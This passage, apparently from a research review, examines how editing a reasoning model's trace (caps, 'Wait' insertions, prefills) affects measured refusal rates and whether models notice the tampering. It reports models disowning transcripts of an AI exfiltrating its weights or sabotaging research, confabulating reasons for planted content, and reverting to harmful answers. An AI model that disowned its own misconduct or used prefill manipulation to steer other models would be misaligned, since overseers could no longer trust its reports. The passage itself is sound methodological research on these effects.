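Adding a cue to prompt the answer is a further change. "Final Answer:" comes from mathematics, where every question has an answer, and after a harmful request it may lead the model to give one rather than refuse. A system prompt that forbids explanations would probably have a stronger effect of the same kind. Both are guesses, because the studies that devised these cues measured accuracy.

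If an experimenter only caps the reasoning, the cue appears in more traces at short caps than at long ones. Suppose the cue lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points wherever it appears, and that a 200-token cap cuts off 90% of traces while a 4,000-token cap cuts off 5%. If the model's true refusal rate is 70% at both caps, the experimenter measures 61% and 69.5%, and longer reasoning seems to make the model safer. If the true rate falls from 78% at the short cap to 70% at the long one, the experimenter measures 69% and 69.5% and misses the drop.

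Budget forcing in both directions avoids this problem. Every trace ends exactly at its budget, so all of them get the same cue. The cue may still raise or lower all the refusal rates, but it is less likely to create a difference between them. However, traces that would have ended early now need added words to reach the budget.

*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a gentler cap. It starts raising the probability of a line break and of the end marker near 95% of the budget, and forces the end marker only at the limit. This gives the model a chance to stop at a more natural place, but it also means the experimenter influences the last part of the trace.

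### Traces that never reach an answer

Some experiments stop generating at a token limit without closing the reasoning, which leaves no answer to grade. Teknium's group had a 14-billion-parameter model that ran out of tokens on 60% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They trained it to close its reasoning at 30,000 tokens, using examples that targeted the decision to stop, not the reasoning itself. Unfinished runs fell to 0.1%, and the score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, unfinished runs fell from 25.9% to 0.1%, but the score also fell, from 48.7 to 46.8. The large gain in programming probably came mostly from letting the model reach an answer.

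In a safety experiment, a run without an answer is neither a refusal nor compliance. If the experimenter counts it as "did not comply", any length limit that produces many such runs will look safe.

Closing the reasoning and leaving room for the answer are also separate changes, though experimenters often make them together. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a total limit of 512 tokens with a setup that closed the reasoning after 512 tokens and allowed another 1,500 for the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the share of outputs that hit the limit fell by 53 to 97 percentage points, depending on the task. The paper attributes the drop to the two changes together, because the comparison can't isolate the effect of forced closing.

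### Capping and extending are different experiments

The *s1* paper plotted capped and extended runs on one curve, with accuracy rising as the model used more tokens. Extending the model's reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers on a 30-problem test.

Guojun Wu analyzed the two halves of the curve separately on the same test. Lower caps reduced accuracy in all four models tested this way, including *s1*'s own. The models that normally write short solutions began to fail when the cap was about 100 tokens below what they needed, but the *s1* model could still answer correctly with a third of its original output, probably because long traces contain a lot of repetition.

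Adding "Wait" had a much weaker and less consistent effect. For four of the models, Wu added the word after the finished response and sent the whole conversation back, which asked the model to look again at a complete answer. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% both before the first "Wait" and after the second, and it kept its answer about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time after the second "Wait". The *s1* model switched back and forth between answers on a few problems, so its score depended on when the experimenter stopped adding "Wait".

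Most of the rising curve therefore comes from capping. It shows that interrupting a model makes it do worse, not that reasoning beyond its natural end makes it do better. On refusals, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often under tighter caps. That finding also comes from capping alone, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the models reasoned for longer than they normally do.

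### What "Wait" adds besides tokens

In an example from *s1*, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is appended, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three. The extra tokens gave it room to recount, but the word "Wait" was also a cue to do so.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested several words. They blocked the end marker twice in each trace and added either nothing or one of three words each time:

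| Procedure | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| End marker blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The advantage of "Wait" on AIME is one problem. The difference between adding nothing and adding "Hmm" is about 14 problems on MATH500 and 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These differences are small, but they suggest that blocking the end marker is not a neutral way to lengthen a trace. With nothing added, the model did slightly worse on two of the three tests than when it stopped naturally.

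For refusals, the effect of "Wait" could depend on what the model was about to do. Suppose each "Wait" reverses 5% of refusals and 5% of decisions to comply. If the model refuses 70% of a set of requests, 3.5% of all runs change from refusal to compliance and 1.5% change the other way, so the refusal rate falls to 68%. If it refuses 30% of a set, the rate rises to 32%. An experimenter using the first set would conclude that longer reasoning weakens refusal, and one using the second would conclude that it strengthens refusal, though neither has measured an effect of length.

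The number of added words matters too. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two ways to extend a trace. The experimenter can add "Wait" a set number of times and let the length vary, or keep adding it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens, so that the number of "Wait"s varies. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and each "Wait" yields 200 more. A borderline request with a natural trace of 1,600 tokens needs two "Wait"s, but a flagrant request with one of 200 tokens needs nine. The final traces are equally long, but the model has been prompted to reconsider the flagrant request far more often.

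Ri and colleagues extended traces without adding a word such as "Wait". They blocked the end marker and let the model choose among the remaining tokens until it had used up the extra budget. Refusal rates changed little for either the 2,500 harmful prompts or the 2,885 benign ones. This method tests the effect of extra tokens alone better than adding "Wait" does, but a model that has finished its reasoning may have little to add. Muennighoff's group found that blocking the end marker too often can send a model into repetitive loops. If the extra text mostly repeats the earlier reasoning, the result shows that repetition has little effect on refusal, but new reasoning could still affect it.

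### Answering now and reasoning on

After a cut, the experimenter can close the reasoning and ask for an answer, or leave it open and let the model continue. The two procedures keep the same partial trace but measure different things. For a request $x$ and a partial trace $c$, closing the reasoning measures

$$q_{\text{now}}(c) = P(Y = 1 \mid x, c, \text{end}),$$

the chance that the model would refuse if it had to answer immediately. Letting it continue measures

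$$q_{\text{on}}(c) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x, c)\; P(Y = 1 \mid x, c, r, \text{end}),$$

where $r$ is the rest of the reasoning. This is the chance of a refusal averaged over all the ways the trace might still develop.

For example, the padlock trace could be cut after the burglary sentence, leaving two sentences. If the model has to answer immediately (closed reasoning), it might refuse 90% of the time, because the concern about burglary is the last thing in its trace. If it can continue from the same two sentences (open reasoning), it might notice 90% of the time that the shed belongs to the woman and help her, so the refusal rate would be 10%.

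Both numbers are valid, but they suit different purposes. The closed version is right for a product that limits reasoning and has to answer at the limit. The open version is better for finding out when a model settles on an answer, because it allows later reasoning to change the outcome. Researchers who confuse the two could easily conclude that a decision was final when the model had no chance to revise it.

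### When the decision to refuse settles

The claim by Ri and colleagues that the outcome rarely changes after the first part of the trace rests largely on a prefix experiment. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight responses that refuse, their measure is

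$$\text{continuation variance} = E\big[4q(1-q)\big],$$

averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every response were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875, a little below 1 because eight flips seldom split exactly four to four.

At the 20% cut, the average value was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. An average of 0.2 could mean that every partial trace was equally undecided, with a refusal rate of about 6% or 94%, or that 23% of the traces had a 50% refusal rate and the other 77% were fully settled. The low average therefore shows that most traces give consistent answers by that point, but a sizeable minority may not.

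It also matters whether the researchers closed the reasoning at the cut, but they do not say so explicitly for this experiment. They write that they sampled "final responses" from each cut, which suggests that they closed it, and they force the model to answer in a related appendix experiment. But they also conclude that later thinking rarely changes the model's early decision, which would follow more directly if the model had been free to think further.

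If they did close it, low variance means that the model gives the same answer each time it is interrupted at that point, but its answer could still change if it kept reasoning. In the padlock example, the closed refusal rate of 90% and the open rate of 10% give the same continuation variance, 0.36, though the typical answers are opposite. Detecting such a change requires comparing the refusal rates at different cuts as well as the variances. The appendix does report rates, and compliance tended to rise with the reasoning budget in three of the four models, while GPT-OSS-20B moved toward refusal. If some of that movement came after the 20% point, the reasoning was still changing outcomes even though the responses from each cut mostly agreed.

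The group also looked at places where a trace switches between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, which occurred in 15% to 34% of rollouts. The researchers cut the trace just before and just after each switch and sampled 100 final responses from both points. Between 71% and 92% of the switches produced no statistically significant change in the refusal rate. Most of these came when at least 95% of the responses already gave the same answer. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

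Yamaguchi and colleagues cut a trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, they had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times. In the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ten outcomes usually agreed after the first few sentences, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement increased gradually over the trace.

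The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-OSS-20B, but the choice of prompts alone could explain this. Ri's group used its prompt sets without selecting for undecided cases. Yamaguchi's group drew 32 prompts per model from those where the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within one. The standard deviation of the compliance scores had to be at least 0.43 across traces, where the maximum is about 0.5, and at most 0.03 within a trace. For all-or-nothing scores, the rarer outcome therefore made up at least about a quarter of the responses.

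These criteria guarantee that the outcomes disagree at the start of the reasoning and agree by the end, so the experiment can show only how quickly agreement develops between those points, not how common such prompts are. Suppose 15% of all prompts are contested, with a continuation variance of 0.8 at the 20% cut, and the other 85% are settled from the start. The average variance across all prompts is then 0.12, well below 0.2. Ri's group would correctly report that the outcome settles early on its prompts, and Yamaguchi's group would correctly report that it settles gradually on theirs.

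How the cut is handled may also contribute, since closing the reasoning there would hide any disagreement that arises later in the trace. A direct test would complete the same partial traces from GPT-OSS-20B both with the reasoning closed at the cut and with it left open to continue.

### Assigned and realized length

A model may not keep to its assigned length. Muennighoff's group trained a model to follow a token limit stated in the prompt, but it stayed within the limit in only two of five settings. The researchers say this is because the model cannot count tokens reliably. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used a similar number of tokens.

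A larger limit does not guarantee longer reasoning. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B wrote about 27,000 tokens on average on AIME problems with a 64,000-token budget. After training under a 4,000-token limit, it wrote only about 5,000 with the 64,000-token budget. An experiment that compared limits of 8,000 and 64,000 tokens on the trained model would therefore be comparing reasoning of similar length.

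It is then tempting to sort the runs by the length they actually reached. But this brings back the selection problem that the intervention was meant to remove. Suppose there are 500 flagrant requests, which the model refuses 95% of the time after about 300 tokens, and 500 borderline ones, which it refuses 55% of the time after about 1,500. Neither length nor the cut has any effect on refusals. The experimenter runs every request once with a cap of 500 tokens and once with a cap of 2,000:

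| Comparison | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned cap of 500 tokens | 1,000 | 750 (75%) |
| Assigned cap of 2,000 tokens | 1,000 | 750 (75%) |
| Realized length of 500 tokens or fewer | 1,500 | 1,225 (82%) |
| Realized length above 500 tokens | 500 | 275 (55%) |

Comparing assigned caps correctly shows no effect. Comparing realized lengths makes longer reasoning appear to lower refusals by 27 percentage points, because only borderline requests under the higher cap go beyond 500 tokens. Discarding runs that stopped well short of their budget produces the same error.

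Muennighoff's group found that selecting traces by length can reverse the relationship between length and accuracy. When they set the length by budget forcing, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with length, with an average slope of 15 on the paper's scale. When they instead sampled the same model repeatedly until a trace fit under a given limit, the slope was −35. The tightest limit took an average of 655 tries. In one problem they examined, a short trace went straight to the correct approach, while a longer one backtracked a lot. They suggest that traces tend to stay short when the model is on the right track from the beginning. Every problem appeared at every limit, so the selection acted on the traces within each problem, and differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the reversal.

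Comparing assigned lengths dilutes real effects. Suppose that in the example above, longer reasoning on borderline requests raises refusals by 10 points. The flagrant requests finish in 300 tokens under either cap, so the overall difference is only 5 points. Dividing the 5 points by 0.5, the share of requests whose length changed, recovers the 10. Economists call this correction an instrumental-variable estimate, and it requires assuming that the assigned cap affects refusals only through the length of the reasoning. That assumption is doubtful here because a cap also leaves thoughts unfinished and may add a cue. It is safer to report the effect of the assigned length, together with the lengths the model actually produced.

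### Different ways to reach the same length

A single word at the start of a trace can change its length considerably. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were usually longer than those that began with "To" or "First", and the difference remained when the researchers forced the first word. They then kept the first 200 tokens of existing traces, changed only the first of these, and let the model continue:

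| Model | Original opening ("Okay" or "Alright") | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1,461 more tokens | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen, 7B | 1,019 more tokens | 483 | 347 |
| Llama, 8B | 1,348 more tokens | 683 | 666 |

The other 199 tokens were identical, yet the remaining reasoning shrank by about half to three quarters. Accuracy fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. Conversely, replacing a short opening with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510 in the smallest model, but only from 43 to 75 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

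This is partly because the first word still influences the model's choices at a few points much later in the trace. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from using the first word at those points, the length gap between traces beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. An edit at the start of a trace can therefore have effects that do not appear in the text immediately after it.

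Liu's group also describes earlier work that shortened traces by preventing the model from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". An experimenter who wants traces of about 500 tokens could therefore cap them, ban these words or force "To" as the first word. The capped traces would break off mid-reasoning. Traces without "Wait" and "Hmm" would reach a conclusion but contain less reconsideration. Traces that start with "To" would also reach a conclusion, but they may approach the request differently from the beginning. In the models Yamaguchi's group tested, a small change in the opening sentence could decide whether the model refused or complied. There is therefore no reason to expect the three sets to have the same refusal rate.

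A model can also move its reasoning from the reasoning block into its answer while the number of tokens stays the same. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model a finished reasoning block that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then worked through the problem in its answer. With a limit of 700 tokens in total, it scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned in the usual way and was cut off at the same limit. The limit often interrupts the usual reasoning before it makes much progress, whereas the model with the fake block goes straight to a solution.

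The fake block also shows that a model with an empty reasoning trace can still reason in its answer. If a model does this with a borderline request, a condition labelled "zero reasoning tokens" may contain much deliberation, and an experimenter who counts only the tokens inside the reasoning markers will miss it.

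## Models that notice their reasoning was altered

Most interventions leave something in the model's turn that the model did not write, even if only an early end marker. A model that recognizes this may change its answer as a result, for instance because it concludes that someone is testing it. Transcripts are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a model can recognize foreign text without mentioning it. It can also stop following the foreign text without having recognized it as foreign.

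### Detection, resistance and unprompted remarks

Suppose an experimenter inserts "This is a burglary, so I should refuse" into the padlock trace. Resistance is when the model returns to its usual answer despite the inserted text, in this case by explaining the bolt cutters anyway. Detection is when the model says yes if later asked whether any of its reasoning came from outside. An unprompted remark is when the model writes in the trace, unasked, that the thought is not its own. Any of these can occur without the others. Doubt about a step, such as "Wait, no", doesn't count as detection.

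### A test with trivial preferences

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured detection and resistance separately. They started with trivial preferences rather than harmful material, because a model that rejects a harmful prefill may be refusing the content, whoever wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether one would rather knit a scarf or fold origami. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they kept 652 questions.

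They then tampered with the model's turn in three ways:

- Altered thinking: the model continues from the opening of a reasoning trace that leans toward one option and breaks off mid-sentence.
- Altered answer: the model continues from about 25 words of an answer that commits to one option.
- Altered earlier turn: the model sees a complete earlier answer under its own name, and the user asks for a final choice.

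The inserted text argued either against the model's usual choice (opposite direction) or for it (same direction). The same-direction text is a control because it is also foreign to the model but does not contradict its usual choice. In the main test, each model wrote its own tampering text on request, so the style was fairly close to its own. The text was still off-policy because the model would not normally have argued for the opposite option.

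After the model had answered, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else, and allowed no reasoning before the reply. They scored detection as

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"inserted"} \mid \text{altered}) + P(\text{"my own"} \mid \text{unaltered})\big],$$

so a model that always gives the same reply gets 50%. With altered thinking in the opposite direction, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never flagged unaltered text, so the second term is 100% and the first is only about 35%. In other words, it noticed roughly a third of the edits. It resisted in 48.6% of the runs.

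The published percentages for altered thinking also give the overlap between the two, to within a point or so:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Returned to its usual choice | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Said that text was inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Said that all of it was its own | 25% | 40% |

Models did not detect the tampering in half of the cases where they resisted it, and they followed the inserted text in about a third of the cases where they did detect it. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08) across all combinations of model, kind of tampering and direction.

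Within the table, though, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice more often in the runs it flagged (about two thirds) than in the others (just under 40%). Noticing the tampering may have made it resist, but the question about tampering came after the answer, so resisting may instead have led it to report tampering. In one example, Opus 4.5 observed that its reasoning favored saltwater while its answer was freshwater, and it took this contradiction, which arose only because it had resisted, as a sign of tampering.

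### Style affects detection and preference affects resistance

To separate the cues, Wang's group had other models paraphrase the inserted text without changing its argument. In the three Anthropic models tested, paraphrasing multiplied the odds of detection (flagged runs per unflagged run) by 4.7 to 22.7. Inserting text that argued against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only about 1.7 to 1.8, and the effect was not statistically significant in the smallest model.

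Resistance followed the opposite pattern from detection. Across eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference, while rewriting the text had only small and inconsistent effects. The detection pattern is less general than the resistance pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the text's direction and not its style.

The other four models almost never detected anything in the main test, but that may only mean that the edits were too subtle for them. When the researchers rewrote the text in capitals, Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0% of it. When they rewrote it in a babyish internet dialect, Gemma flagged 95.7%. (Such a style may also draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the main ones.)

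A smaller test with 331 serious questions is more relevant to refusal experiments. The questions asked, for example, whether an action is morally acceptable or whether the model would endorse seeking power. On altered thinking, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. When the model objected openly, it criticized the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, and essentially never said that someone else had written the text.

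Requests for harmful help are probably more like these questions than like a choice between knitting and origami. If so, resistance without detection is the more common problem in refusal experiments, and asking the model about tampering won't reveal it. Resistance also rose steeply with how consistently Opus 4.5 had preferred one option, while detection stayed flat. This is another reason to expect edits to have little effect on flagrant requests.

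### Cues that have little to do with authorship

A model can correctly deny writing a text for reasons other than recognizing who wrote it. Wang and colleagues could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so they opened a visible thinking tag in the model's response and put the text there. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered thinking, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, mostly that tag.

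The tag can't be the whole reason, because the unaltered thinking responses printed in the paper contain it too, and Opus 4.5 flagged no unaltered responses in the main test. The explanations Opus 4.5 gave may also not be its real reasons. Still, the 67.6% comes from a visible imitation of reasoning, and detection could be higher or lower in the hidden traces these models normally produce.

Formatting also misled the models in another test. The researchers saved transcripts, reloaded them with the evaluation software Inspect, and asked models whether they had written them. When it reloaded the transcripts, Inspect added tags to messages by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The transcript viewer did not show these tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts from 34% to 10%.

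Success also misled some models, which were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the program worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful repair as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." If this carries over to edited reasoning, a model might disown a trace because it ends in failure, which cutting or scrambling the trace makes more likely.

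The paper's most striking figure has a similar weakness. The researchers gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier messages in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not measure false positives. A model that disowns all bad behavior, including its own, would score just as well. This is a realistic worry, because Claude Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its own successful programming transcripts.

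### Models rarely mention tampering unasked

In another experiment, the same group showed 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant message either left alone or replaced by text from another source. When asked to rate how suspicious that message was, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message above an original one about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

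In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one message with an unrelated passage about a software library. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100. But when it continued the conversation, it answered the distressed user sensibly and did not mention the passage. Searching reasoning traces for complaints about tampering would have missed this case.

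Indirect questions don't reveal much either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the experimenters inserted hints to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of a list, and also asked models why the item was missing. Models cited the hint's reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of their replies when it was hateful and 14.2% to 70.9% when it was respectable, depending on the model. The question did not mention tampering, and a reply counted only if the model presented the reason as its own, so the low rates can't show whether the models recognized the hint as foreign and kept quiet about it.

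A case study in the same paper suggests that models usually take such text for their own. The model wrote that the user wanted the item left out when the hint was in the user's prompt, but wrote "I should avoid" it when the same hint was in the trace. Models can also invent an innocent explanation for planted content. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), experimenters planted the concept of an antibiotic in a 7-billion-parameter model that had to write a haiku about a quark. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics.

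### Tests on the native reasoning of open models

With open models, researchers can edit the real trace. In informal 2025 experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, researchers warned the model that they might modify its thoughts. They kept the first half of its trace from a math problem, altered it, and had the model finish the problem and report whether anyone had changed its reasoning.

Detection rose as the experimenters removed or inserted more random tokens and as they removed more sentences, but it stayed below 50% even for large changes. When they replaced one sentence with "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek-R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 1.4%. They had trouble getting GPT-OSS-120B to understand that anyone could change its reasoning, which may partly explain its low rate.

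One of these experiments resembles a refusal test. The experimenters instructed DeepSeek-R1 to act as a harmful medical assistant and to call out any tampering, then inserted a reminder to give safe and ethical advice. The model identified tampering in 38% of the runs with a reminder and 2% of those without. Harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%.

False alarms became common when instructions conflicted. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that it would be removed if it performed too well, the model reported tampering in 20% of unaltered runs, compared with 0.1% under ordinary instructions. It often seemed confused about which wrong answer to give. A harmful request might create a similar conflict between the user's wishes and the model's safety training, so experiments need to measure false alarms on the same requests they use for the edits.

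In a larger study, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 117 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Half of the traces were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models did no better than guessing in early trials without a warning, and the researchers warned them in all later trials. Even then, most models could not reliably tell when the second half of a trace was missing on two of the three question sets. They tended to do better when the edit was a single sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

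The models mostly failed to notice an inserted sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the step before it, and accuracy fell below 50%. They were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that models respond to oddities in reasoning in general and have no special sense of their own style. They ran each question only once, so they could have missed small abilities. With 198 questions, an accuracy of up to about 57% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

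Opus 4.5's large apparent lead over the open models is partly due to how the studies report their results. DeepSeek-R1's 38% is a share of altered runs, and the comparable share for Opus 4.5 is about 35%, not 67.6%. The two shares also come from very different conditions. Before it began, DeepSeek-R1 was told to look out for tampering, whereas Opus 4.5 was told of the possibility only after it had answered.

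The edits also differ. Long mathematical traces are already repetitive and often incoherent, so a few missing sentences hardly stand out, and the model can still check its answer. The preference test inserted an argument for a choice the model doesn't normally make, behind a visible tag. But detection also depends on the model. In the preference test, the open models DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-coder hardly detected any of the standard edits, which agrees with the weak results on native reasoning.

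### How noticing can imitate or hide an effect of length

Larger changes to a trace's length usually require bigger edits. Padding a trace by 2,000 tokens, for example, inserts more foreign text, or more "Wait"s, than padding it by 200. If models notice bigger edits more often, their suspicion will increase with assigned length. The results could then look like a dose-response curve, in which a larger dose has a larger effect, even if length itself has no effect.

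This is an inference. Detection rose with the amount of damage in the informal experiments, but they did not vary length alone or measure how detection affected refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests when it suspects tampering and 70% otherwise, however long its reasoning is. An experimenter pads the traces with 0, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the model becomes suspicious in 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of runs. The measured refusal rates are then 70%, 72%, 74% and 78%. Suspicion causes the whole increase, but longer reasoning appears to make the model safer, and the smooth curve makes this more convincing.

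Resistance can also hide a real effect. In the next example, longer deliberation increases refusals, but the model discards the inserted deliberation more often as its length grows. In the runs where the model discards it, the refusal rate returns to its usual 70%.

| Inserted tokens | Refusals if the model accepted the text | Runs in which it resists | Measured refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 70% |
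| 500 | 74% | 25% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 50% | 73.5% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 75% | 73% |

The experimenter would conclude that the benefit of reasoning levels off after 500 tokens, though the true effect keeps growing.

Napa and colleagues found that models often missed the deletion of half of a trace but tended to notice a single irrelevant sentence more often. Detection therefore seems to depend more on how conspicuous an edit is than on how much text it affects. A clean cut of any length in an open model's trace may go largely unnoticed. Filler text and repeated cues are riskier because the model has more chances to notice something odd as they accumulate.

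A model that distrusts inserted text may comply more often if the text argues for refusing, and refuse more often if it argues for complying. For example, DeepSeek-R1 went back to its harmful plan when it rejected the inserted safety reminder as tampering. A general suspicion of being tested could also make the model more careful whatever the text says, although none of these experiments measured that.

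If suspicion occurs in x% of runs and changes the answer only in those runs, it can move the refusal rate by at most x percentage points. Based on unprompted remarks, that limit would be below one point in the conversation test; based on prompted detection in Opus 4.5, it would be about 35 points. Which limit applies depends on whether a model acts on recognition it doesn't express. Wang's group observed only behavior, so they could not tell whether a model that says "inserted" afterwards had recognized the text while answering or only when asked.

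### Remedies and their costs

Models detect altered reasoning much less often when the inserted text matches their own style. When Wang and colleagues showed the writer of the inserted text five unaltered responses from the target model, Opus 4.5's detection of altered thinking fell from 34% to 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 89% to 4%. This takes little extra work, since the experimenter only has to collect a few of the model's own responses. Resistance fell much less, because the inserted text still argued against the model's preference. However, in the conversation test, several models found paraphrased messages and imitations of another model's style slightly more suspicious than plain replacements.

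Formatting traces are easier to remove, provided the experimenter looks for them in the model's raw input rather than in a transcript viewer. Saving and reloading the unedited runs the same way as the edited ones also helps, because any leftover tags then appear in both. If a closed model doesn't accept edits to its native reasoning, the visible thinking tag has to stay, and the experimenter can only report it as a limitation.

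Researchers should ask a model about tampering after it answers, because a warning beforehand changes the behavior under study. A system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 about possible prefills raised its resistance to them by 17 to 45 percentage points. With the prompt, the model also departed from unaltered earlier answers in 12% of runs, compared with 1% without it.

Asking the model after it has answered whether its reasoning was altered doesn't affect the answer, but the detection rate depends heavily on the wording of the question. Opus 4.5 detected fewer edits when the question did not mention prefill attacks, and it detected 95% of thinking edits under the strongest prompting. The experimenter therefore has to use the same question for every length and include unaltered runs to measure how often the model falsely reports an edit.

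Discarding the runs that the model flagged selects runs partly by their outcome, much like sorting runs by realized length. In the table for Opus 4.5, it would reduce measured resistance from 49% to about 38%, because the model flagged a larger share of the runs in which it had resisted. It is safer to keep every run and report the detection rate at each length. A sham edit, which disturbs the trace in the same way but leaves out the ingredient under test, can then help show how much of the difference comes from the disturbance.

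Newer models may also detect edits more often than older ones. On the conversation test, where guessing scores 0.50, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.52, Claude Sonnet 4 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.80. These models differ in size as well as age, so the scores don't establish a trend. But the study tested no closed models newer than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so an experimenter who uses a later one can't assume it will overlook the same edits.

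## Random variation and the number of samples needed

Because sampling is random, two groups of rollouts usually have slightly different refusal rates even when the experimenter treats them identically. The likely size of this difference depends on the number of answers and on how many different prompts and traces they come from.

### Three layers of variation

Suppose an experimenter collects several traces for each of many requests, and several answers for each trace. Some requests will get more refusals than others. For the same request, some traces may lead to refusal and others to compliance. Even with the same trace, the model may refuse in one answer and comply in another.

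For a single prompt, let $q$ be the probability of a refusal given a particular trace. The variance of an answer then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(q)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}} + \underbrace{E[q(1-q)]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}.$$

With many prompts there is a third part, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, which is the variance of the prompts' average refusal rates.

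Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. For example, one model might get 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another 52, with neither model ever changing its answers. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the gap, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse it. Extra rollouts reduce only prediction noise. They are enough for a claim about one fixed set of prompts, but a claim about harmful requests in general also needs many prompts.

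### How much of the variation comes from the trace

The comparison by Yamaguchi and colleagues, with five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, separates the two lower layers. Their main set has 1,946 prompts, and for this analysis they added 500 borderline ones because some models refused so much of the main set. They computed the standard deviation of the compliance scores for each prompt, first over all 25 answers and then within each trace, and averaged over prompts:

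| Model | All answers to a prompt | Trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would appear even if the trace had no influence, because standard deviations from five answers tend to be lower than those from 25. Suppose 24 answers to a prompt are refusals and one complies. The standard deviation of all 25 is 0.196. The compliant answer belongs to one of the five traces. That trace has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other four have 0, so the average within traces is 0.08. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, the effect is much weaker, with a drop from about 0.49 to 0.43.

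Chance alone could produce reductions of between 12% and 59%, depending on how lopsided the outcomes are. The reductions in the first three models fall within that range, so these averages can't show how much the trace matters in those models. The 93% reduction in GPT-OSS-20B is well outside it. Shuffling each prompt's 25 answers among its five traces and recomputing the average would give the right baseline for each model.

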